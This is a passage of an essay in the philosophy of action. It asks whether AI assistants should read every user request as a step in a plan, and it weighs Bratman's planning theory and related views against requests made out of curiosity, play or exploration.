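# Do requests to AI assistants belong to plans? The objection from curiosity, play and open-ended use

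## What does it mean to treat a request as part of a plan?

People ask AI assistants to draft letters, find faults in software, explain a diagnosis or settle a bet. Their designers have to decide whether an assistant should serve the literal words of a request, the wishes behind them or the user's interests at large. One view draws on the planning theory of intention, which the American philosopher Michael Bratman has developed since the early 1980s. On this view, a request is a step in a larger plan that the user is already carrying out, and a good assistant works out what that plan is and helps with it.

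Treating a request as part of a plan can help an assistant give a more useful answer. Somebody who asks for a consulate's opening hours is probably after a visa, and an assistant that recognizes this can add that the visa desk closes at noon. But many requests do not look like steps in a plan. People also ask things out of curiosity, in play, or to see what a new program will do. If those requests serve no plan, an assistant designed to look for plans will credit people with goals they do not have. Judging this objection requires being clear about what Bratman means by a plan.

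### Bratman's planning theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three senses of the word: an intention for the future (to finish an article by the end of the month), the intention with which someone acts (she is typing in order to write an introductory sentence), and doing something intentionally (she is typing these words on purpose). Philosophers disagree about which to explain first. An older tradition, going back to Elizabeth Anscombe, starts from intentional action, while Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) starts from intentions for the future.

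His reason is that people are "planning creatures". They decide in advance what to do, sometimes choosing between options that attract them equally, and the decision then guides them in a way that desires and beliefs do not. For example, someone who knows she cannot both play basketball and finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but she would be irrational to *intend* to do both. Bratman concludes that intentions are distinct states of mind rather than combinations of desires and beliefs, and that they typically belong to larger plans.

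A plan, in this sense, is also a state of mind. Someone who has a plan is settled on a course of action, usually an incomplete one, that guides their later thought and action. A wish or a passing aim is not enough, so a man who would love to see the Pacific one day does not yet have a plan to go there. Knowing how to do something is not enough either. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) distinguish the plans an agent has adopted from "plans-as-recipes", which are ways of achieving effects that the agent merely knows about. This distinction matters a good deal for assistants because a question may fit a recipe perfectly even though the person asking has not adopted it.

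Most plans are partial, meaning that the end is settled while some or all of the steps are still open. Bratman, Israel and Pollack describe someone who decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but leaves for later which route to take and which credit card to use. Plans can also leave periods of time open. The same person may have scheduled a lecture, a meeting and a time to fetch her child from school, but decided nothing for the hours in between. Partial plans are reasonable because people cannot foresee much, and the details of a far-off plan are often not worth working out yet.

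Plans also have an order, with ends above and means below. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, gives the case of a student who plans to earn a law degree and, under that plan, to concentrate on criminal law. She can switch to tort law and still plan to earn the degree.

Bratman describes three main functions of plans in a person's thinking. A plan *settles* a practical question, so that she need not keep deliberating about it. It *poses problems about means*, such as how to get to a place she has decided to visit. It also *filters options*, so that she doesn't spend time weighing any that would make the plan impossible. In his later writing, Bratman also includes guiding action itself. These functions are useful because deliberation takes time, and the longer it takes, the more her circumstances may change.

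Plans can do these jobs only if they meet certain demands. Suppose a woman decides in the morning to read a certain book today. She then has to work out whether to borrow it from the library or buy it. *Means-end coherence* is the demand that she fill in the plan, in good time, with whatever steps she believes it needs. She violates this demand if she lets both the library and the shop close without doing anything to get the book, while still intending to read it today. *Consistency* is the demand that she be able to carry out all her plans together in the world as she believes it to be. If she intends to pay for the book in cash, she cannot also plan to spend all her cash at lunch. If she has decided only to buy the book, she can do both, since she can pay by card. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, adds *stability* over time. If she kept reopening the whole question on the way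 to the shop, she would gain little from having decided.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman holds that "almost all of our intentional activity" occurs within planned activity that extends over time and takes its structure from earlier partial plans. The objection seems to dispute this claim. The word "almost" leaves room for exceptions, and Bratman discusses spontaneous action. More importantly, an act can occur within planned activity without serving it. Suppose a man on a platform, waiting for a train he planned to catch, wonders how long it would take to walk along the line instead and looks it up. His question occurs during a planned journey but does nothing to further it. So even if Bratman's claim were true of every question anyone ever typed, it would not follow that each question was a means to something.

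### From the user's intentions to the user's plans

Discussions of what an AI should serve often begin from *intent alignment*, a notion from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained it as the property that an AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that the AI must act on something like a hypothesis about what the user wants, such as apples or oranges. It is not enough that the AI and the user both happen to want as many apples as possible.

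The "intent" in the name is therefore the AI's. Kenton and colleagues' *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes the problem as creating an agent that *intends* to do what a human *wants*, and adds that such an agent may still make mistakes. The definition of intent alignment does not mention plans. If a user wants only a number, an intent-aligned assistant tries to give her the number. An assistant that sincerely but wrongly believes she is planning an expedition is still intent-aligned, because it is trying to do what she wants and has misjudged what that is. So the objection from curiosity does not refute intent alignment.

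The planning picture requires two further steps. The first replaces what the user wants with what she intends. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists "expressed intentions" among the possible targets of alignment. With this target, "the agent does what I intend it to do", which avoids the problem King Midas had when his wish was granted literally. The second step is Bratman's claim that intentions are typically elements in plans. If helping someone means doing what she intends, and what she intends belongs to a plan, then understanding her request means finding that plan.

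Both steps are open to doubt. Bratman's own example of the basketball player shows that someone can want to do something without intending to do it. And "typically" allows exceptions. Gabriel himself remarks that artificial agents will sometimes have to decide well without "well-formed intentions from a human operator".

The argument predates today's assistants. Hobbs writes in the undated draft *Intention, Information, and Structure in Discourse* that, from the mid-1970s, the standard view in research on language and AI was that a speaker is carrying out a plan, an utterance is an action in that plan, and the hearer's job is to discover the plan and the utterance's role in it. He takes an example from dialogues that Barbara Grosz collected between an expert and an apprentice who was repairing an air compressor in another room. The expert tells the apprentice to tighten a bolt with a ratchet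 wrench. The apprentice asks what a ratchet wrench is, and the expert answers that it is between the wheel puller and the box wrenches.

This is a poor definition but a very helpful answer. The apprentice wants to use the wrench, so she has to know where it is, and to know that, she has to know what it is. The expert skips the question she asked, what the wrench is, and answers the one above it in her plan, where the wrench is.

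Allen and Perrault turned this kind of understanding into a procedure in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (1979). Their program played the clerk at a railway information booth. It identified the traveller's literal act, used inference rules to reconstruct the plan behind it, searched the plan for obstacles (goals that the traveller could not easily reach without help), and built its reply around those obstacles. For example, a traveller who asks "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" literally wants to find out whether the clerk knows. From this, the program infers that she wants the clerk to tell her the time, and therefore that she wants to know it, so it replies, "Yes, at 3:15."

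The program followed the principle that helpful behaviour consists largely of adopting another agent's goal and trying to achieve it. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), illustrate this with a customer who asks a store clerk where the steaks are and hears "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them. He might do this even if the customer had meant to get them himself.

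These programs worked in settings where the assumption that requests belong to plans was very nearly true. Perrault and Allen chose the railway station because conversations there are short and serve a "limited set of goals". Somebody at the counter is almost certainly there about a train. Similarly, the expert knew that the apprentice had a compressor in pieces in front of her. In both cases the hearer could assume there was a plan and only had to work out which plan it was and how far it had got. An assistant that takes questions on any subject from anyone can't rely on its setting to justify that assumption.

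Bratman, Israel and Pollack's 1988 paper connected Bratman's philosophy with this line of AI research. It sketched an artificial agent that stored beliefs, desires and intentions separately and organised its intentions into plans. One component proposed means to ends the agent had already adopted, a filter removed options that conflicted with its existing plans, and the agent deliberated about the rest. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, calls the resulting research programme a notable instance of a philosophical theory having a significant impact on AI. The design also included an "opportunity analyzer", which proposed options in response to changes in the surroundings, so not every option had to be a means to something the agent already intended.

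An agent of this kind manages its own plans, but a collaborative assistant also has to deal with somebody else's. In *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving*, Ferguson and Allen (2006) describe an assistant they built for office work on the belief-desire-intention model, and they consider how it should interpret "I want to purchase an LCD projector for my class." The user might be reporting a wish, so "OK" would be enough. She might be announcing something she will do herself, so "Good luck with that" would be suitable. Or she might be proposing that she and the assistant make the purchase together. The program uses context and a model of the user to choose among these readings, but one of its rules of thumb is to prefer the collaborative one whenever possible, because the system is an assistant.

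That ground concerns what the program is for and is not evidence about the user. The difference hardly matters in an office where people do buy projectors, and this user has at least said what she wants. It starts to matter once the program has to supply the goal as well.

Some authors state this view without exceptions. Steel (1984), in *Discourse as planned action*, holds that a question such as "why did she say this here?" must have an answer of the form "because she wanted to do so-and-so", and that discourse will be incomprehensible where no such answer exists. *Intent Signal Theory* (2026), a framework for studying prompts, makes a similar claim: "Before any prompt is composed, the user holds a latent goal state". On this account, the prompt conveys the goal imperfectly, and the framework measures how much of it gets through. This description is accurate for the framework's own example,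 a user who had enterprise clients and her own benchmarking criteria in mind but mentioned neither.

Hobbs thought the standard view needed a supplement. He agreed that a hearer has to work out why a speaker said something. But the hearer can't observe the speaker's plan and has to infer it from the words, so the words must already mean something to him. Hobbs also pointed out that people often talk with strangers and manage well enough without knowing their specific goals.

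### One message, three senders

Consider the message "How long would it take to walk from Lisbon to Vladivostok?" Three people send it to an assistant, word for word.

The first has decided to walk across the continent from the Atlantic to the Pacific, but her plan is still partial, because she hasn't settled the route, the starting month or the budget. One problem her plan poses is how long the walk will take, which determines how much money she needs and where she will be when winter comes. The plan also filters out answers she can't use, such as a figure that assumes she never rests.

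The second is a novelist whose plan is to finish her book. One of her characters deserts from a garrison and walks home, and she needs to know whether he could plausibly arrive before his daughter's wedding. Her plan also makes some answers better than others, though different ones. A good answer would assume the roads of the century in which the story is set and ignore present-day visa rules.

The third noticed on a map that the two cities are at opposite ends of the land, and became curious. He might enjoy hearing how the figure compares with some famous journey. He will put his phone away once he has read the answer.

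The walker and the novelist each have a *further purpose*, which is something else they want to use the answer to bring about. Their requests are *planful*, meaning that each serves a plan the user already has, although neither user mentions it. The third user made his request intentionally, but it is *unplanful* because it serves no plan of his beyond itself.

Suppose the assistant replies to all three with a schedule of stages and a list of border crossings that need attention. By choosing what to include, it has implicitly made a *goal attribution*, a conclusion about what the user wants to achieve. The attribution is correct for the walker. The novelist also has a goal, but the assistant has mistaken it for a different one. The man who wondered has no plan at all, and crediting him with one is *over-attribution*. These two errors look identical in the transcript but need different remedies.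 Guessing better among possible plans would help the novelist but not the man who wondered, because any plan would be wrong for him.

### The objection, premise by premise

The objection runs as follows.

1. On the planning picture, every request is a step in a plan of the user's.
2. Many requests to AI assistants are not steps in any plan.
3. So an assistant that follows the planning picture will attribute goals to users who do not have them.
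4. An assistant that acts on goals its user does not have serves that user badly.

If all four premises are true, the planning picture is a poor guide to what an assistant should serve, at least for the requests in premise 2.

Premise 1 is trivial if planning to find out the answer counts as a plan, since anyone who sincerely asks a question wants the answer and asks in order to get it. The railway program inferred only that the traveller wanted to know when the Windsor train left, and its inferences would have been just as sound for a trainspotter. On this reading, the man with the map has a plan too, so premise 2 is false and nothing interesting follows about how to help him. Premise 1 has content only if the plan extends beyond getting the answer.

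Read that way, premise 1 is stronger than anything Bratman says in the passage about "almost all". But it is easy to slide from his theory to the premise. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that whenever people eat, exercise or socialise, they do it because they intend to, and then moves directly to the roles Bratman gives intentions, such as posing problems and screening out other options. It is disputed whether someone who eats a biscuit on purpose always has an intention that plays those roles. So the test for premise 1 is whether a person can act intentionally without a plan.

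A defender of the planning picture may instead accept premise 1 and attack premise 2, by arguing that curiosity, play and exploration are just loose plans. Whether they are is partly a philosophical question, but justifying the word "many" also requires measuring how much use of AI assistants serves no plan.

Premise 3 does not follow from the first two alone, because an assistant might generally follow the planning picture and still notice when it does not apply. The premise needs an explanation of why a system that looks for goals would find them where there are none. Researchers are actively studying such systems. In one experiment in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), for instance, a language model lists a person's stated goals along with any missing goals it thinks the person had. Premise 4 depends on how much harm it does to attribute to users a goal they do not have, which might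 be considerable or might amount to one unnecessary paragraph. If the objection survives these challenges, designers will want to know how an assistant can tell whether a request serves a plan, and what it should do when there is no plan.

Premise 2 also comes in different strengths, and people who argue about it are often defending one and attacking another.

In its strongest form, the claim that a request belongs to no plan means that the user has no plan at all. She asks on purpose, but she has not settled on any course of action. This is hard to establish for anyone with a job, a household or a dinner to cook, since such a person nearly always has some plan.

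On a more modest version of the objection, the user may have many plans, but the request serves none of them. The man on the platform is the model case. He has a train to catch and a day arranged around it, and his question about walking the line fills time that the plan left free. This version works as well as the strongest one, because an assistant that looks for the plan behind his question will go wrong whether he has no plans or twenty unrelated ones. It is also compatible with Bratman's claim about almost all intentional activity.

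On the weakest version, the request does serve a plan, but a *thin* one, such as "to pass the evening pleasantly" or "to stay well informed", which is so general that almost any request would fit it. Bratman's three jobs provide a test of whether such a plan helps the assistant. The walker's plan poses definite problems and rules out definite answers, so an assistant that discovers it learns something about how to reply. A plan to pass the evening pleasantly settles very little, poses hardly any problem the assistant could solve, and rules out almost no replies. It would allow a bare figure, a comparison with Roman legions or a joke about shoes. Premise 1 is then true but doesn't help the assistant choose a reply. Over-attribution is still possible, but here it means replacing the user's thin plan with a more specific one that he doesn't have.

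None of these versions involves impulse, and none should, because impulse concerns how a request came about, while serving a plan depends on what the request is for. Suppose the walker is on a bus, thinking about something else, when she realizes she doesn't know how long the whole thing will take. She pulls out her phone and types the question within seconds, without deliberating. Her request is impulsive, but it serves her plan, since the plan had left that question open and she needs the answer to fill it in. The man with the map might have no signal when he first wonders, so he writes the question on his hand and asks it that evening, as he had decided to. Although he planned to ask, the answer doesn't serve any further plan.

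## Can a person act intentionally without a plan?

According to premise 2, many requests to AI assistants are not steps in any plan. The premise would be false if acting intentionally always required a plan. The man who noticed Lisbon and Vladivostok on a map asked his question intentionally, so he would then have had a plan even if he denied it. Philosophers of action have debated similar cases for decades, usually with examples such as doodling and catching balls.

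### "For no particular reason"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it asks for the agent's reason. A man who replies "I didn't realize I was doing that" rejects the question, and he was not doing it intentionally. But Anscombe also allowed answers such as "I just thought I would" and "For no particular reason", and gave doodling as an example. She thought that someone who answers this way still accepts the question, just as a man with an empty pocket does when he is asked how much money is in it and says "None".

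O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks the analogy fails. Zero is a quantity, so it can answer "How much?" But someone who asks "Why are you raising your hand?" wants to know what recommended raising it, and "No reason" doesn't tell them. A person who gives that reply is correcting the questioner, much as someone asked why they stole the tarts might say "I didn't steal the tarts!" O'Brien concludes that there are intentional actions to which Anscombe's question does not apply.

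The two philosophers disagree about the question, but both hold that someone can raise a hand idly and intentionally. O'Brien's argument depends on this, because a hand that went up by itself would not be a counterexample. So on either view, some intentional acts are done for no reason, let alone as part of a plan.

O'Brien does add a point that a defender of the planning picture could use. Adults with sophisticated rational capacities typically act only when something recommends the action to them, so an act done for no reason is nonstandard for such agents. But a question can be asked for a reason without belonging to a plan, so this point doesn't threaten the word "many" in premise 2. The man with the map asks because he wants to know, and if a friend had asked him why, he would probably have said "I was curious". That is a good reason for asking, even though he has no further purpose.

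A second argument starts from a proposal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers, that doing something intentionally is always doing it in order to do something else. Idle behaviour is one problem for this proposal. Another is that if someone does A in order to do B, and B in order to do C, she must eventually reach something she does for its own sake, and she does that intentionally too.

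The regress shows that every chain has a last link, but it doesn't prove that unplanful acts exist, because the last link could always be something big. The woman who intends to walk from Lisbon to Vladivostok may be doing it for its own sake, after months of preparation, so a person can have a plan for something they do for its own sake. To show that there are unplanful acts, we also need to observe that some chains are short. The man's chain runs only from typing to asking to finding out.

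Sometimes there is hardly a chain of purposes at all. In *Arational Actions* (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse discussed things people do out of emotion, such as jumping for joy, ruffling the hair of someone they love, or gouging the eyes out of a photograph of someone they hate, without believing that this injures anyone. She argued that people do these things intentionally but not in order to achieve anything, and that they would not have done them without the emotion.

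Some messages to assistants are probably like this. A user who types abuse after her fifth failed attempt to fix her printer is in the middle of a plan, but the abuse is not one of its steps, and she may want nothing from the reply. Questions asked out of curiosity are different, because the man with the map asks to find something out.

### Intending something

A defender might answer that the man must at least have *intended* to ask his question, and that an intention is already a small plan.

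Discussions of this question usually start with the philosopher John Searle's distinction between prior intentions and intentions in action. A prior intention is an intention to do something later. An intention in action is an intention to be doing something now, and it can be present without a prior intention, as when someone waves an arm without deciding to beforehand. Proust (2012), in *Action*, summarizes Searle's view that acts without a prior intention are still intentional and share part of their structure with planned action. So the man could have asked intentionally without having planned to ask.

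Searle's distinction helps less than one might hope, because it concerns when an intention is formed. The walker's impulsive question on the bus also had no prior intention behind it, yet it served her plan.

Bratman also doubts that all of Searle's intentions in action are intentions in Bratman's sense. Searle draws partly on the case of William James's patient, who has no feeling in his arm and wrongly thinks he is raising it. Something in the patient's mind was evidently directed at raising the arm. Bratman regards this as evidence for a *volition*, an inner act of willing, and objects that Searle identifies the volition with an intention without argument. For Bratman, a state directed at a movement is an intention only if it also fits with the person's other intentions in the way that planning requires.

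He uses this requirement to attack what he calls the Simple View, that whoever does something intentionally intends to do that very thing. Most people would accept this view without thinking about it. His counterexample is a man playing two video games at once, one with each hand, steering a missile towards a target in each. The man knows that he can't hit both targets, because the machines will shut down if he is about to. But each shot is difficult and there is a reward for hitting either target, so it makes sense to try for both. The player hits the first target, through skill and in just the way he was trying to.

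He surely hit the target intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, he also intended to hit the second, because his attitude to both was exactly the same. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together, which is irrational. His strategy was not irrational, so he can't have had both intentions, and since his attitude to each target was the same, he had neither. He intended something else, perhaps to *try* to hit each one.

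Bratman concludes that acting intentionally requires intending something, though not always the thing one does. He extends the point to foreseen effects. Suppose a marathon runner knows that the race will wear down his sneakers, which are a family heirloom, and notices it happening as he runs. Bratman thinks he wears them down intentionally. But he doesn't intend to, because he isn't looking for ways to wear them down and wouldn't take further steps to do so if they survived the race. The same holds for a user who asks for a very long translation, knowing that it will use up her free messages for the day. So even on Bratman's view, an assistant shouldn't assume that a user intends everything she knowingly does.

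Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, defends the Simple View. He argues that the player intentionally aims at the target and tries to hit it, but has too little control over the missile to hit it intentionally. This is a reasonable reply, but it matters little here, because on both accounts the man with the map intends to find out how long the walk would take. The answer fulfils that intention completely. If a defender wants to call the intention a plan, it is only the trivial plan to get an answer.

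### What Bratman concedes about spontaneous action

Bratman's formula that acting intentionally requires intending something may have exceptions, and he has discussed them more than once. In a footnote to the 1984 paper, he imagines that someone unexpectedly throws him a ball and he reaches up and catches it. He writes that he catches it intentionally, but "perhaps my catching it involves no intention to do something". The catch isn't a reflex, like blinking at the ball as it approaches. If such cases are genuine, his formula would hold only for the central cases of intentional action. He wonders whether a general intention to protect himself from flying objects could cover the catch, and leaves the question for another occasion.

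That occasion came in his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Ally reports that Bratman offers two replies there. The first is that many spontaneous actions may be neither intentional nor unintentional, although the agent controls them and they have a purpose. The second is that others may be intentional because they carry out a long-standing general intention of the kind he had considered in the footnote. He is not sure that the two replies together cover every case.

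Seven years later, in *Moore on Intention and Volition*, a discussion of the legal philosopher Michael Moore, Bratman is still "unsure exactly what to say about such cases." This time he leans towards saying that the catch is voluntary and goal-directed but neither intentional nor unintentional. He adds that if he had punched someone on the nose in the same automatic way, he would still be liable to punishment. In the same article he denies that an agent has to plan in order to act with a purpose, and suggests that cats may act on beliefs and desires alone.

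In 1984 he leaves open whether there can be intentional action without any intention, and in 1994 he suggests avoiding that conclusion by not calling the catch "intentional". On either option, a person can do something voluntary, controlled and purposeful without being in the state of mind that his theory of plans describes. Which label we use doesn't matter to somebody designing an assistant, who needs to know whether there is a plan to serve.

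Ally objects to both of the 1987 replies. If spontaneous actions are mostly not intentional, then few of the routine things we do are intentional, and acting intentionally starts to look like an exception in our lives. Against the appeal to general intentions he cites Oscar Wilde, who boasted that he could make a pun on any subject. Someone proposed the queen, and Wilde answered immediately that "the queen is no subject". Ally thinks it would make no sense to attribute to Wilde a standing intention that covered the remark. I'd have thought

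 he had one, a listener might reply, since he had just boasted that he could do exactly this. Ordinary conversation, which Ally also mentions, is a better example. People answer, tease and change the subject all day long without carrying out a policy of doing so.

The appeal to general intentions still needs attention, because a defender could extend it to the man with the map and say that he was carrying out a standing intention to look things up when he wonders about them. Maybe he has such an intention, but it would be a plan with very little content, and it wouldn't help anyone decide how to answer him.

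Premise 2 also shouldn't rest on the example of the ball, because catching it takes a fraction of a second and Bratman's doubts concern acts that are "relatively automatic and unreflective". Typing a question takes several seconds and some choice of words. The man with the map almost certainly has an intention while he types, so the relevant case is an intention that belongs to no larger plan.

### Velleman's complaint and Pacherie's reply

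The philosopher J. David Velleman has raised this case against Bratman, and the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie sets out his complaint in *Two teleological creation myths*, part of an essay on what intentions are for. In many spontaneous actions, a person intends to do something now without having intended it earlier. Such an intention does not carry the results of past deliberation, prepare for further planning or help anyone to coordinate. On Bratman's account, those functions explain why people have intentions at all, so he seems to leave a large class of intentions without a purpose.

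Ally takes an example from Velleman. Someone unexpectedly offers you a plate of cookies, and you stop to decide whether to have one rather than reaching out by reflex. In deciding, you form an intention, but it may not coordinate any larger plan or give you anything further to work out. Asking an idle question is much more like this than like catching a ball.

Bratman has a partial answer. He points out in the 1984 paper that some present intentions belong to a larger plan for the day, and he thinks all of them must be consistent with a person's other intentions. That seems right even for the cookie, since you can't rationally intend to eat it while intending to fast until dinner. But an intention can be consistent with a person's plans without serving any of them, as it was for the man on the platform.

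Pacherie accepts the complaint and offers a different remedy. She argues in *Control* that Bratman and Velleman both overlook a practical job of present intentions, which is to guide and monitor an action while it is going on. People need this because they make mistakes. Someone who intends to visit a colleague may go to the wrong door, or pull a door she should push, and her intention has to include some way of noticing and correcting the error.

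Much of this control is automatic. Pacherie describes an experiment by Castiello and colleagues in which people reached for a target that sometimes moved after they had started. They were told to correct their reach and to shout "Tah!" as soon as they noticed the change. Their hands began to correct more than 300 milliseconds before they shouted. Pisella and colleagues later told people to stop if the target moved, but their hands involuntarily followed it for about 200 milliseconds. When two targets swapped colours instead of places, the automatic corrections disappeared. People who were told to stop did so, and those who were told to follow the right colour took noticeably longer to do it. Pacherie infers that some corrections depend on intention. She adds, following Harry Frankfurt, that a person controls an action intentionally even when automatic processes alone guide it, as long as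 intentional control would have stepped in if needed.

These experiments are about arm movements, so applying them to typing takes some extrapolation, but the basic idea carries over easily. The man with the map types "Vladivostock", sees that it looks wrong and fixes it. He would aim at the right result and check his progress towards it whether or not he wanted the answer for anything else. If Pacherie is right, an intention can guide his typing from the first letter to the last without belonging to a larger plan. So a carefully worded question is weak evidence of a further purpose, since the care may only show that the sender wants to get this question right.

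Velleman's own remedy was to deny that intentions have any special function. As Pacherie explains in *Velleman’s spandrel*, he thinks they are a by-product of curiosity and self-awareness, because a creature that wants to understand its surroundings, and realizes that it is part of them, will also want to understand its own behaviour. Pacherie replies that it is hard to see how curiosity could benefit a creature unless the resulting knowledge affected what the creature did. Even if curiosity is practical in this sense, as a defender of the planning picture might argue, a curious person need not be aiming at the benefit curiosity brings to the species. Similarly, a man eating a peach need not be carrying out a plan to survive, even though hunger keeps animals alive.

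### Unplanned activity and its value

Gingerich (2022), in *Spontaneous Freedom*, treats acting without a plan as something people have good reason to want, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as a difficulty for theories of planning. His main example is Peter Walsh in Virginia Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway*, who has come to London from India to arrange a divorce. Standing in Trafalgar Square, with almost nobody aware that he is in the city, Peter suddenly feels utterly free and wanders off. Gingerich calls the stroll unplanned because it "neither constitutes nor forms a part of" any plan that Peter or anyone else has previously deliberated about and settled on. Peter still has plans, and may well file for the divorce later that day, but the stroll is not part of them.

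Gingerich distinguishes spontaneous freedom from habit. When he makes coffee in the morning, he doesn't plan his movements either. But he has no attitude about whether earlier decisions settled what he is doing, and if he thought about it, he could trace the routine back to decisions such as buying a coffee grinder. Peter, by contrast, feels that nothing has settled where he will go. By this standard, a user who asks an assistant for a joke every morning is acting out of habit rather than spontaneous freedom, though her request may serve no plan.

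Gingerich's definition of "unplanned" is also narrower than "unplanful" in one respect. In one version of the example, the man with the map has no signal, so he writes the question on his hand and asks it that evening, as he had decided to. If he thought it over before deciding, his asking *constitutes* a plan he had already settled on, so Gingerich would not call it unplanned. But it is still unplanful, because it isn't part of anything further.

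Gingerich gives three reasons to value such activity. It makes possible a kind of art whose excitement depends on the artist not following a plan, as when Keith Richards plays a riff without a fixed end in mind. It lets people exercise what Hannah Arendt called the capacity to begin something new. And it brings relief, because people discover there is more to them than the part that deliberates and plans.

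He doesn't think spontaneity is always good. The heroine of Agnès Varda's film *Vagabond* gives up office work to wander around Languedoc, and ends up freezing to death in a ditch. He also doesn't think spontaneity always matters much, and he allows that choosing what to do in the five minutes between two lectures may be too small to count. Most idle questions are about that small, so it would be a stretch to claim that each one realizes the values he describes. But his argument does count against an idea that comes naturally to anyone building a helpful machine, that a person without a plan is missing something a good assistant should supply.

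### Steps inside an act and a plan above it

The most serious challenge comes from philosophers who think that planlike structure belongs to action itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* calls this the calculative view and names Candace Vogler and Michael Thompson as its most prominent advocates. This view is harder to answer than Bratman's theory because it doesn't depend on what is going on in anyone's mind. The fact that the man with the map had settled on nothing in advance therefore doesn't count against it.

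Vogler starts from Anscombe's question "Why?" Asked why she is chopping nuts, a cook says she is making a salad. She is explaining the chopping as one step in a larger action that has a finishing point. She chops the hazelnuts, slices three persimmons, adds watercress and tosses everything with the dressing, and then the salad is finished. Each step is rational because it leads towards that point. If she went on chopping nuts after finishing the salad, she would be irrational. Vogler allows that some actions, perhaps blinking, may be "atomic", with no further actions as parts, but just about any action worth discussing has parts. She holds that whenever, or almost whenever, people have a reason to do something, they have a reason of this part-to-whole kind.

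Thompson goes further and holds that every action consists of smaller ones. He also thinks that "I want to make a salad" describes how far along the action is, rather than a desire that causes the chopping. Somebody who wants to make a salad may not have begun to plan it, somebody who intends to is at the planning stage, and somebody who is making one has started. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards intending to do something as a way of being in progress towards doing it, however slight the progress.

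In the Lisbon example, the man unlocks his phone, opens the assistant, types eleven words, presses send and reads the reply. He types "Lisbon" because he is asking how long it would take to walk from there. Each step has its place, and if he typed "Lisbon" nine times he would be making the same mistake as the cook who can't stop chopping. So the calculative view is true of his message, which is unlike a blink.

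But all of this structure is inside the act. The planning picture requires the whole message to contribute to something larger, and that doesn't follow from the message having steps of its own, just as a novel with chapters need not belong to a series. The walker, the novelist and the man with the map all go through the same steps to send the same words. They differ only in what, if anything, the message is a step towards.

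We can even state this difference in the terms of the calculative view. "I'm asking because I'm walking to Vladivostok" is the kind of explanation Thompson thinks basic, and it is true of the walker. On his view she may already be walking there, in a faint sense, while she sits on a bus. The novelist can say "I'm asking because I'm writing a book." The man with the map can only say "I'm asking because I'm trying to find out", which adds nothing to the question.

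It would be odd for Vogler to insist that finding something out must itself be part of a larger action. On her account, an action has a point at which it is finished. If every action were a step in a larger one, nobody would ever finish anything except as a stage of something else. So there must be outermost actions, which are not steps in larger ones. Her view doesn't require these to be large, so they could include making a salad or something even smaller, such as finding out how far it is to Vladivostok.

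Anscombe thought that even an outermost action needs some explanation. She held that an action as a whole must have a *point*, such as pleasure or health, if we are to understand it as an action. But she did not think of the point as a further step. If the man says that the distance is interesting, he has told us the point of asking, and we don't have to look for a project that his interest serves. Anscombe left it unclear how a point differs from a reason. Even so, an assistant needs to distinguish a point from a further step, because when someone asks only out of interest, there is no next step for it to carry out.

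Premise 2 therefore requires little from the philosophy of action. It requires only that a request can be the outermost thing its sender is doing, even if the man has a reason, an intention or a series of steps. Neither Bratman nor the defenders of the calculative view give any good ground for denying that. But the premise is about many requests, and the philosophy of action can show only that such requests are possible, not that they are common. The case of a single message also doesn't settle what to say when the man has spent the whole evening with his atlas and this is his twentieth question. Each question might then be part of a longer activity, which a defender could say is his plan.

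## Are curiosity, play and exploration just loose plans?

By the end of the evening, the man with the atlas has asked about the distance to Vladivostok, the width of Russian railway tracks, the ferries on Lake Baikal and whether anyone lives on the Diomede Islands. He asked none of these questions as a step toward another. But a defender of the planning picture can reply that the messages, taken together, have some unity, and that the man could have described the evening in advance as a few hours of exploring the map. The defender calls that a plan which leaves the topics open, much as Bratman's shopper left open her route to the bookstore.

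This is a better reply than pointing to the trivial plan to get an answer, and it fits Bratman's theory. Bratman (1987) holds that plans help people organize their activities over time and with each other. A plan to spend the evening with an atlas can do some of that, since the man may turn down an invitation because of it. Bratman also recognizes policies, which are intentions for a recurring kind of occasion, such as fastening a seat belt whenever one drives. So if someone had no plan for the evening, the defender can still say they were acting on a policy of following up whatever interests them.

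Whether we can treat curiosity, play and exploration as loose plans depends on what such plans do. If they settle questions, raise problems about means or rule out options, an assistant can use them to decide how to help.

### Curiosity with and without a question

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne distinguished two kinds of exploration. In *specific* exploration, a person or animal looks for a particular piece of missing information. In *diversive* exploration, a bored person or animal looks for stimulation from any sufficiently interesting source. Reading about bees to find out why they dance is specific exploration, while reading about them to relieve boredom is diversive, though most people would call both curiosity.

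The planning theorist can explain specific exploration well. Jane Friedman (2020), in *Zetetic Epistemology*, identifies three key moments in a typical inquiry: the inquirer starts to wonder about a question, starts working on it, and settles it. In her example, she walks along a waterfront and wonders why everyone calls their boat "S.S." something, but she drops the question because she is busy with her walk. A week later she wins a boat and has to name it, so she looks the letters up. She finds that they stand for "steam screw" and decides against them because her boat is a canoe. The question was idle on the waterfront but had become a step in a plan a week later. If she had typed it into her phone during the walk, her request would not have belonged to a plan.

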